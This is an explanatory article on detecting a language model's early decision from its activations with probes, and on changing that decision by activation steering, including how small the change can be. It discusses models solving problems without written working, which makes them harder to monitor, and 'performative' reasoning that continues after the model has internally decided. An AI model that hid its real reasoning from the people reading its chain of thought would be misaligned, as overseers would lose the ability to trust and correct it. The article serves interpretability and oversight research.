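# Changing a language model's final answer after its early decision has been detected

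## What does it mean to detect a model's decision early and change it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Often, a simple statistical classifier can predict the answer from the numbers inside the model before the reasoning starts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether slightly altering those numbers, or editing a few words of the text, changes the answer. They measure how small the alteration can be, how often it works and how it affects the rest of the output.

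Most of these experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because researchers need a copy of a model to examine its internal workings. The strongest models of late 2026 are far larger, so the results may not carry over to them. The experiments still have practical relevance because developers oversee AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most.

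### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the text so far, a transformer computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. It then runs the model again for the next token, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

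In each round the model represents every token as a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, computes an update from that information and the token's current vector, and adds the update to the vector. The vector is therefore a running sum, and at the top of the stack the model converts the sum at the latest token into probabilities for the next one. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Its value at a given layer and token is the model's activation there, written h.

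Two facts about transformers make the experiments possible. First, each layer reads from the residual stream, so a change at layer 20 affects every layer above it. Second, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nothing the model writes later can alter the activation at the end of the prompt. A researcher can therefore run a finished transcript through the model in one pass and recover that activation exactly as it was before the model began reasoning.

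A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Reasoning models write long chains of thought because their developers trained them to, either by reinforcement learning (rewarding responses that turn out well) or on the output of a model trained that way. The transformer processes a chain of thought like any other text, and its attention can draw on both that text and the original question while the model writes the answer. The answer may therefore depend on the written reasoning, on what the model computed while processing the prompt, or on both, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

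### Reading a decision

In each experiment in this field, researchers read the decision from the activations, make a small change, and compare the final output with that of a run without the change.

Tool use is a convenient example because the model either calls a tool or doesn't. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave models a user's request along with a list of functions they could call. One request was to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only function available was one that sets the volume. Without intervention, Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model with about 4 billion parameters, wrote that changing the volume does not play music, and it did not call the function. If an observer can predict the outcome from the model's activations before the model states it, the outcome counts as an early decision, though the term does not imply that the outcome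 is settled.

The usual instrument for the prediction is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as its input. To build one, researchers run the model on many requests, save the activation at the last token before the reasoning begins, and label each activation by what the model went on to do (which may differ from what it should have done). A linear probe then computes a single number, the logit:

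g = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until g tends to be positive for activations that preceded a tool call and negative for the rest. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), turns g into a probability, and g = 0 gives 50%. For the "Baby Shark" request, the probe gave a tool call a probability of 0.16, or a logit of about −1.7.

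There is an even simpler way to find a direction that separates the two outcomes, and it needs no training at all. Average the activations that preceded a tool call, average those that did not, and subtract:

v = (mean activation, tool) − (mean activation, no tool)

This is the mean-difference direction, which can also serve as a probe. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) scored each activation by how closely it aligned with v. The vectors w and v generally differ because training can fit w to any quirk of the data that helps separate the groups, whereas v depends only on the group means. Esakkiraja and colleagues read the decision with a trained w and used v to try to change it.

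Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random request on which the model called a tool than to a random one on which it did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes that read the activations before any reasoning often reach above 0.9. AUROC measures only how the probe ranks requests, so a probe could have an AUROC of 1 and still put every probability above 50%, which would make it predict a tool call every time.

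### Changing it and comparing

To change the decision from the inside, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

This intervention, called steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the layers above compute from h' instead of h. A positive steering strength α pushes the model toward a tool call, and a negative α pushes it away. Steering shifts the probe's logit by α(w·v), so a large enough α will change the probe's reading unless w and v are at right angles. Whether it also changes the model's behavior has to be tested by experiment. In the "Baby Shark" case, steering Qwen3-4B at α = 12 did change its behavior, and the model called the volume function and set the volume to 100.

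A strength of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing how long the model's activation vectors are. On a second benchmark, Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of up to 30 for another model, GLM-Z1-9B, because its activation vectors there were much longer. The same v can also have different effects in different places because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the result depends on the activation it is added to and on everything the network computes afterwards.

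Steering is usually applied at many tokens, although the formula makes it look like a single change. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote its response. Cox and colleagues added theirs at every token after the prompt, including the tokens that state the final answer. A small change at each token may add up to a large effect over several hundred tokens.

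The comparison step gives a flip rate, the share of examples whose final answer or action changes under the intervention. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed it separately for each direction of steering. They took 100 requests on which the unsteered model had not called a tool and counted how many led to a call after steering. They also took 100 requests on which it had called a tool and counted how many no longer led to a call.

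Some of those flips might have happened without steering. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so an answer can change from one run to the next, and runs at α = 0 show how often. A harder problem is that any large enough disturbance may change a model's answer, whatever its direction. Researchers test for this with a random-direction control, in which they add an equally long vector that points in an unrelated direction and count the flips again. Cox and colleagues drew a new random vector for each example, at right angles to v. On their yes/no tasks, the flip rate with these vectors tended to level off near 50%, which is what one would expect if the disruption left the model guessing. A 50% flip rate on a two-way question can therefore mean either that the steering vector captures the decision or that adding it disrupted the model enough to make it guess.

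As a different check, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar size taken from another two-way decision (whether a statement in a logic test is true or false) and got no flips. This is good evidence that the tool-call direction is related to tool calls. It is weaker evidence about whether arbitrary disturbances would cause flips, because they tested one unrelated direction, while a random control would involve many.

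### Origins in 2023

The approach joins two older lines of work. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked only with text, using a model of 175 billion parameters. They cut its chain of thought short and asked for the answer at once, or inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In the cutting test, the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced steering by activation addition. They subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", added the difference while a model continued the words "I hate you because", and got a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings,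 added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Vectors from a single pair of prompts did not work consistently, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) built them from a dataset of contrasting pairs, much as researchers compute mean-difference directions now.

### Predictable, fixed and causal

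It takes separate evidence to show that a probe can predict a model's answer, that the model has already decided on that answer, and that the probe has found what makes the decision. These claims are easy to confuse.

An answer is predictable if a probe predicts it well on examples kept out of the probe's training. That is a correlation, and it can have trivial causes. In When2Call, the main benchmark that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, some requests come with an empty list of tools. A probe that had learned only to detect an empty list would correctly predict a fair number of refusals, yet pushing the activation toward "the list is longer" might not change the model's choice.

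An answer is fixed only if nothing that happens later can change it. A probe cannot establish this, because it is trained on runs in which nobody intervened. Nor can finding the point of commitment, after which the model's preferred answer no longer changes along a given response, because that does not show what would have happened had the text gone differently. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.9992, yet steering against the call stopped the model from making it. In another, a user asked about the weather in Quintana Roo. The probe put the probability at 1.00, and under the same steering the model wrote more than three times as much reasoning but still made exactly the same call. These two hand-picked cases show that steering can succeed or fail when the probe's reading is close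 to 1, but they don't show how common each outcome is.

Cox and colleagues found a similar gap by editing text. In one of their tasks, models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Probes predicted the answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in all five models. Yet when they replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers changed in every model. They treat whether an answer forms early and whether something can later override it as separate questions, and these results make that distinction necessary.

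Steering with a control tests the causal claim that moving the activation along the predictive direction changes the answer more than an equally long push in another direction. A positive result supports only that claim. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens that state the answer, so part of their effect could come from changing the choice of the last word without changing the earlier decision. They also suspect that their direction represents a general concept such as "implausible" rather than "my answer is no". They conclude that the direction is causal and relevant to the answer, but leave open whether steering changes the mechanism the model ordinarily uses to decide.

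The causal claim and the fixed claim are also in tension. If a modest push along v flips an answer, that is evidence both that the direction matters and that the answer was not fixed, at least not against a push of that size. A failed push is harder to interpret, because the answer may have been robust, the direction may have been wrong, or α may have been too small.

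## How early can a model's final answer be read from its activations?

For many yes/no questions and tool requests, a probe can predict the outcome before the model writes its first word of reasoning. On arithmetic, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, early predictions are much less accurate, and they improve as the model works through the problem.

### Before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between tasks. They tested five instruction-tuned models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which were trained to follow instructions but not to write long reasoning. Besides spotting anachronisms, the models judged whether a conclusion followed in a small logic puzzle, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the activation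 at the final colon. They computed a mean-difference direction from 500 questions per task and used it to score 500 new ones.

On the social questions, the AUROC was at least 0.99 in every model, about as high as on anachronisms. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sports and from 0.69 to 0.88 on the logic puzzles. Cox and colleagues attribute the low scores to how much written reasoning helps on those questions. If a model works out the answer while it writes, the activation before the first step can't contain it. Writing out the steps raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the puzzles from 65% to 90%, but left its accuracy on anachronisms almost unchanged.

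This explains the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. On the logic puzzles, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning but also had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A possible reason is that Gemma 2 2B was often close to guessing, which would make its answers hard to predict. It solved only 62% of these puzzles, which have two possible answers.

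A low AUROC also doesn't prove that the model had no early answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer at once, no model changed more than 20% of its answers to the logic puzzles. They tried this only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model could still compute something while processing the extra words. Still, a linear probe at a single token may have missed some answers that the model could already give.

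For tool calls, Esakkiraja and colleagues trained separate probes for different layers and for nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. Before the first reasoning token, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end.

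They suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. It could also come from the token position being probed. The last token of the prompt plays the same role in every example, but the token 5% of the way through may be a comma in one response and part of a function name in another, and the model need not represent its choice at every such token.

The first and last readings agreed on more than 80% of requests. Unrelated yes/no predictions would agree about half the time, so the link is strong, but the reasoning could still change a fair number of decisions. Early agreement was lower in a third model, GPT-OSS-20B. Cox and colleagues also found this model harder to read than the instruction-tuned ones on every task except anachronisms, and they suspect that reasoning models settle more of their answers while writing.

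### While the model reasons

Researchers can check a probe against the cutting test that Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, which needs no training. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let models finish reasoning, then cut the reasoning after each sentence. At each cut, they added the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening characters of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. They also did this with no reasoning at all to get a starting answer for comparison.

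Averaged over all tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. When the model had to choose one tool from a list, it kept the same choice throughout in 98% of cases. It kept the same answer on 59% of multiple-choice questions and 19% of math problems with a numerical answer. The tool figure is so high partly because the setup forced the model to pick a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether the model would call a tool at all, which leaves more to decide.

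Cutting nearly all of the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the math problems. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping the reasoning when the probe detected this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by no more than about 2 points on either task. Much of the later reasoning therefore made no difference to the answer, even on tasks that required the earlier reasoning.

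An answer that never changes may still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the forced answer stayed the same throughout on 39% of questions. Only 5% of the final answers were correct, so most of those stable answers must have been wrong from the start.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared MMLU-Redux, which is mainly recall questions, with GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question in both sets has four options. At each step of the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe and with forced answering. They also gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which option the first model would choose.

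On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, and Gemini caught up only later. On the science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of Gemini rose over a response. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two slopes was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. The contrast between recall and science was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in text after it has become confident internally.

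Some of the gap arises because Gemini was instructed to give no answer unless the text showed a clear leaning. A response that reviews all four options before choosing one would look undecided under that rule, even without deliberate concealment. The text also carried some information about confidence. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Corrections and reconsiderations were less than half as frequent per step in those responses as in the others.

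Larger models' answers were easier to read. Averaged over all positions in a response, the probe predicted the recall answers with 55% accuracy in a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% in one with 32 billion, and 88% in the full model. The smaller versions are Qwen models trained on R1's output, so size isn't the only difference. Still, early readings on easy questions may well work better in the strongest current models than in the small ones most researchers study.

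### Measuring commitment without a probe

A forced answer shows which option the model favors at a given point, but not always by how much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this margin from the model's probabilities. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers is even and had it fill in a five-line template. The first four lines give two partial sums, the total, and its parity. The last line is "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

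At every token before the verdict, they computed the probability that the model would write the "yes" ending at that very point. This is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens, each given the text before it. If several wordings count as "yes", their probabilities are added. They did the same for "no" and took the difference of the logarithms:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

Suppose P(yes) is 0.001 and P(no) is 0.0001. Both are small because the model is about to write the next line of the template, not the verdict. But "yes" is ten times as likely as "no", so δ = log 10, or about 2.3. The logistic function converts this to a 91% probability of "yes", given that the model answers either "yes" or "no". δ is negative when "no" is more likely.

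The commitment time is the first token before the verdict at which δ favors the model's final answer, has a size of at least 2 (a confidence of 88%), and does not change sign again before the verdict. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict. Zhang and colleagues measured the lead on the original task and three variations, then repeated the experiment with a stricter output format.

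| Task | Mean tokens to verdict | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Same question, reworded template | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Same question, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

In the main experiment, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict on average. This lead is measured to the verdict line, but the fourth line of the parity template (e.g. "parity = even") already gives the answer away. The median lead on the original task was only 10 tokens, roughly the length of the last two lines, so in a typical response the model may have committed at about the time it finished the sum. The comparison task looks more like an early decision, since the commitment came about five tokens into the response. A rough estimate is often enough to tell which of two sums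 is larger, but not whether a total is even.

δ follows the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is right. On the comparison task, the model got 10 of 64 questions wrong, and in 8 of those δ had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before the verdict. A linear readout of the layer 21 activations also recovered δ, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 on the three parity tasks, although a readout fitted to one prompt format often did much worse on another.

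Commitment in this sense can be identified only in retrospect, because two of the three conditions depend on what happens later. On the original task, δ changed sign about four times per response before it settled. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that could run during generation, which stopped once δ reached an absolute value of 2 and had kept its sign for three tokens. This rule picked the eventual answer 95% of the time on the comparison task, but only 51% to 52% of the time on the three parity tasks, no better than chance. Rules tuned to each task reached 89% to 100% in the stricter format, but only after the model had completed 35% to 75% of the response.

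### Prompts with no predetermined outcome

Zhang and colleagues generated every response without randomness, so each prompt had only one possible outcome, but with the usual random sampling a prompt can have several. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters prompts that allow two kinds of behavior, such as complying with a harmful request or refusing it, and sampled ten responses to each. Depending on the model and the dataset, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both behaviors.

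This definition of uncertainty is broad, because one exception in ten responses is enough. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten responses. For many of the "uncertain" prompts, one outcome may therefore have been much more likely than the other.

Even so, the result limits what an early probe can predict. The activation at the end of the prompt is identical in all ten runs, so a probe at that point can estimate how likely each outcome is, but can't predict which one a particular run will produce. If a model complies in seven runs out of ten, the best possible prediction is right 70% of the time. The near-perfect scores of Cox and colleagues on anachronisms and social questions therefore imply that almost all of those questions had one dominant answer. Their choice of tasks helped produce that consistency, as did sampling with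 less randomness (a temperature of 0.7, against 1.0 for Kortukov and colleagues).

Kortukov and colleagues looked for where uncertain runs are decided by cutting responses after each sentence and sampling ten continuations from every cut. In one example, the model went on to comply in seven of ten continuations after an opening that began "Okay, so I need to", but in four of ten after "Alright, so I need to". They present this as a case where a trivial difference in wording matters, but with so few samples, the gap could easily be chance.

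They then trained linear probes on the activations at the ends of sentences to predict these percentages for new prompts. The probes identified the more likely behavior with 64% to 91% accuracy and exceeded 70% in 20 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Their probability estimates were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 on free-form tasks and by 0.2 to 0.3 on multiple-choice ones. Some of that error comes from the labels, since a percentage based on ten samples can have a standard error of up to 0.16.

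Probes were much worse at predicting the outcome from early reasoning when they were trained only on the text of final answers. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that a model represents a behavior it has already shown differently from one it is likely to show later.

### A decision or a feature of the question?

A probe can take the same kind of shortcut on the anachronism task as it can with the empty tool lists in When2Call. One question describes someone speaking into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A probe that detects modern objects in old settings would predict the answer whether or not the model had begun to work it out.

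A probe that tracks the model's own answer, rather than the correct one, will predict the model's mistakes. The figures from Cox and colleagues allow a rough test of which one their probe tracks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.99. A probe that recognized only real anachronisms would have disagreed with the model on a third of the questions and could hardly have scored that high, so this probe must have picked up something closer to the model's own judgment.

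That judgment could still be a general concept such as "out of place", as Cox and colleagues suspect. They looked at which words their directions would make more likely if the model converted them straight into token probabilities. For anachronisms, the top words included "impossible" in several models, and for social questions they included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". Many of the other top words were meaningless fragments, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A better test would use the same statements but ask whether each one is free of anachronisms. The direction would then point to the opposite answer if it represents "out of place", but not if it represents "my answer is yes".

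The probe may also work out part of the answer itself, rather than only reading it from the activations. Boppana and colleagues needed a more powerful probe than the usual linear one, which reached only 32% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 when it had to work at every token of a response. Their attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, combines their activations and classifies the result, reached 88%. To show that it wasn't solving the questions on its own, they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%, about chance. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because no classifier trained on random labels can predict new answers, however powerful it is. The control mainly shows that no answers leaked from the training data into the test.

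The comparison of layers is more informative. A probe that solved the questions from their wording alone should have had some success at the first layer, where the wording is already available. In DeepSeek-R1, the final answer became readable only around layer 20, which suggests that the model had computed it by then. The case is less clear for GPT-OSS 120B, where probes on the first few layers also had some success.

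In a fixed template, a probe meant to measure commitment can also end up measuring position, because the model's confidence tends to rise toward the last line. Zhang and colleagues compressed the activations into two short vectors and trained one to track δ and the other to track the position in the template. On the original task, the first vector predicted δ with a correlation of 0.94 and the second with 0.72. Position therefore accounts for much of the signal, but not all of it. When they shuffled the training labels, the difference between the two vectors disappeared.

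For tool calls, a simple control would be a second classifier given only surface facts about the request, such as the number of available tools and the length of the prompt. If that classifier's AUROC came close to 0.9, the probe's score would be weak evidence that the model had already decided.

The cleanest way to remove the question's influence is to compare responses to the same prompt. If a probe can tell which of them will end in a refusal, it must be detecting a difference between the responses. Kortukov and colleagues collected suitable data, but they scored their probes on all prompts together and compared them with random guesses and the dataset's average. A probe could beat both by recognizing which kinds of prompt usually lead to a refusal. Comparing responses this way also works only once they have diverged. Before the first word, researchers have to intervene to separate a decision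 from the question that produced it.

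## What is the smallest activation change that should move a decision?

When a linear probe detects the decision, simple algebra gives the shortest change to the activation that moves the probe's output to a chosen value. The length of that change varies between requests because some activations lie closer than others to the probe's boundary between the two outcomes.

### The shortest step for a linear probe

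As before, the probe computes the logit g = w·h + b. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the predicted probability of a tool call to a target p₀. Adding a vector d to the activation raises the logit by w·d. Among all vectors of the same length, the one that points along w raises it most, by ‖w‖ times the length of d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The shortest sufficient step therefore points along w/‖w‖, and its length is

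α = (logit(p₀) − g) / ‖w‖

Here logit(p₀) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) converts the target probability into a logit. If the request already meets the target, no step is needed. The same formula gives a negative α when the goal is to lower the probability.

Suppose a probe has ‖w‖ = 2 and a request has g = −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.05. The activation has a length of 60.

| Target probability | Target logit | Step α | Share of the activation's length |
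|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.3% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 10.2% |

The steps are short because an activation has thousands of entries, and most of its length lies in directions that do not affect the probe's output.

A step in any direction other than along w has to be longer. Along a unit vector v, the formula becomes α = (logit(p₀) − g)/(w·v), so every step in the table doubles if v is at 60 degrees to w. This matters for experiments that read the decision with a trained w but push along a mean-difference direction, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did.

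The first row of the table is more trustworthy than the other two. The distance to the 50% boundary depends only on where the boundary lies, but the distance beyond it depends on how steeply the probe's probability rises, which is partly arbitrary. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training probes, reports that a flat boundary could perfectly separate the two classes of training examples in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. In such cases, making w and b larger always improves the fit, and only a penalty on the size of w stops them from growing without limit. If a stronger penalty halved both w and b in the example, the step to 50% would still be 1.5, but the step to 90% would grow from 2.6 to 3.7.

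*Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GCAV, a steering method based on this rule. GCAV trains probes for concepts such as toxicity on small sets of contrasting prompts, then computes a separate steering strength for each new prompt. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, it lowered the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7b-chat's responses from 0.18 to 0.09, while a method with a fixed strength lowered it only to 0.16. The fixed-strength method also built its vector differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting the strength. On the version of the model without chat training, GCAV lowered toxicity from 0.41 to 0.35 at best.

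The rule also works for several probes at once. Each target probability is a linear condition on the strengths, so a standard numerical solver can find the combination with the smallest total strength. A researcher could use this to shift a tool-call decision while keeping another probe's reading within set limits.

Gao and colleagues used the single-probe rule to measure how strong a push different cases need. They steered toward or away from four kinds of text, including sarcasm and hate speech, with a separate push at each of up to 26 layers. They set extreme targets, a probe probability of 0.9999 when steering toward a kind of text and 0.0001 when steering away. The pushes always reached the target, which follows from the rule's algebra. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across the eight settings, but the 90th percentile ranged from 21 to 67, and the largest strength was 249.

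The extreme target explains part of this, since in the example above it makes the step four times as long as the step to 50%. But most of the tail comes from particular layers. In every setting, the largest strength occurred at a layer between 22 and 26. At the layer where the maximum was 249, the median was also 249, so a typical prompt there needed as much strength as the hardest one. Choosing a different layer may therefore reduce the required strength more than choosing easier prompts.

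### Other ways to measure size

A strength of 249 may be moderate at a layer with long activations, so Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length at each token. Even a relative length depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that one can re-express a network's internal states in coordinates that change the distances between activations but not the network's outputs.

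Adding a multiple of a vector v to an activation h turns h toward v and changes its length. *PIXEL* (2025) defines the smallest push by the turn, as the smallest α that raises the cosine similarity between h + αv and v to a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If v has length 1 and h has length 60 and starts at right angles to v, reaching a similarity of 0.1 takes a push of 6 and barely changes the length. Reaching 0.7 takes a push of 59 and increases the length to 84.

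In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of an activation's direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on direction detected concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well as probes trained on the whole vector, while probes trained only on length performed close to chance.

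Length still affected fluency. At a similarity of 0.7 with v, the models predicted ordinary text best when the turned activations were also 20% longer, the largest increase tested. If an activation starts at right angles to v, lengthening it this way moves it 85% of its original length, compared with 76% if its length stays the same, so the smaller change harmed fluency more.

The shortest step also slightly changes nearly every entry of the activation. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) instead edits only the most important entries, but changing fewer entries requires a longer step overall. If the weights in the example were spread evenly over 4,096 entries, the shortest step to 50% would change each entry by about 0.02, while changing only one entry would require moving it by 96. Among pushes that produce the same alignment with the target, *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation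 Steering* (2026) selects the one that least changes the activation's alignment with other meaningful directions.

All these measures describe one push at one token and one layer. If we repeat a push of length 1.5 at 300 tokens and join the pushes into one long vector, its length is about 26. Pushing at several layers increases it further.

### The cost in output probabilities

For most purposes, the size of the vector matters less than how much it changes what the model writes. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If p holds the original next-token probabilities and q the steered ones, it is

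KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as steering makes tokens likely that the model had considered unlikely.

They add a vector u to the activation at the very top of the stack. There the model multiplies the activation by a large matrix W, with one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The push changes the scores by δ = Wu. Let A be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, and let ΔA be the change in A. Since log(qᵢ/pᵢ) = δᵢ − ΔA, averaging over q gives an exact formula:

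KL = Σ qᵢδᵢ − ΔA

For a small push, the first term is approximately the mean of δ under p plus its variance under p. The second is approximately the same mean plus half the variance. Subtracting leaves

KL ≈ ½ Var(Wu) = ½ uᵀFu

where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W is known as the Fisher information matrix, and diag(p) is the matrix with p along its diagonal. A push is cheap if it changes the scores of all likely tokens by about the same amount, and expensive if it changes them relative to each other.

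If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, changing their scores by (0.2, −0.2, 0) gives a variance of 0.04 and a KL divergence of about 0.02 between the old and new distributions. An equally long change of (0, 0, 0.28) gives a KL divergence of zero, because it affects only the third token, which has zero probability.

In a real model the third probability would be tiny instead of zero, and the approximation can then fail badly. Suppose it is one in a million and a push raises the token's score by 14. The formula estimates a divergence of about 0.0001, but the token's probability rises to 55% and the true divergence is 6.9. This is a serious limitation here because flipping a decision often means making an unlikely answer likely.

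Flipping an answer also requires a minimum exact KL divergence. If the model says "yes" with a probability of 5% and "no" otherwise, raising "yes" to 50% produces a divergence of at least 0.83, regardless of which vector is used or where it is applied. The quadratic formula gives 0.21. The same minimum applies to the whole response, because the response includes the answer and its divergence can't be smaller than the answer's. The least disruptive intervention would produce only this minimum divergence and leave the rest of the text as it was.

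Entesari and colleagues prove that their penalty has nearly the same gradient as the divergence of the whole response when the pushes are small and the length is fixed. They don't prove this for large pushes. One complication is that the model predicts all later tokens from text that includes any altered token.

In the experiments, each token position had its own vector, which was adjusted over several rounds to raise a reward, such as a quality score from another model. Across four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the Fisher penalty gave the highest mean reward in five of seven combinations of model and task, and in a sixth it tied for the highest with picking the best of many unsteered responses. For the smallest model, the divergence was also measured on 100 prompts.

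| Method | Mean reward | Combined length of the vectors | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Steering with no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Steering with length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – | – |

Without a penalty, the vectors were 1.4 times as long as with the Fisher penalty, and the divergence was 3.4 times as large. In the quadratic approximation, the extra length alone would account for a factor of about 2, so the Fisher penalty seems to have favored directions that cause less divergence for their length, as well as shorter vectors. The comparison with the length penalty is less informative. That penalty kept the vectors so short that they earned less reward than no steering, and the divergence per unit of squared length was about the same as with the Fisher penalty. The divergence was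 measured on text that the unsteered model had written, so it leaves out differences that build up as the steered model writes its own text. The experiment rewarded better responses, not changed answers, so it doesn't show how little divergence is enough to flip an answer.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) starts from a limit on the KL divergence and scales the steering vector to fit it. It steers at a middle layer, as most experiments on early decisions do. The KL divergence caused by a change at that layer also depends on all the layers above it.

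Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate this with the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how a small change at a middle layer changes the activation at the top. The size of a step d at the middle layer, measured by its effect at the top, is about ½dᵀGd, with G = JᵀFJ. Let q now be the direction in which a concept's score at the top rises fastest. Among all steps that raise the score by the same amount, the smallest by this measure points along G⁻¹q. Moving along q itself is optimal only if G weights every direction equally.

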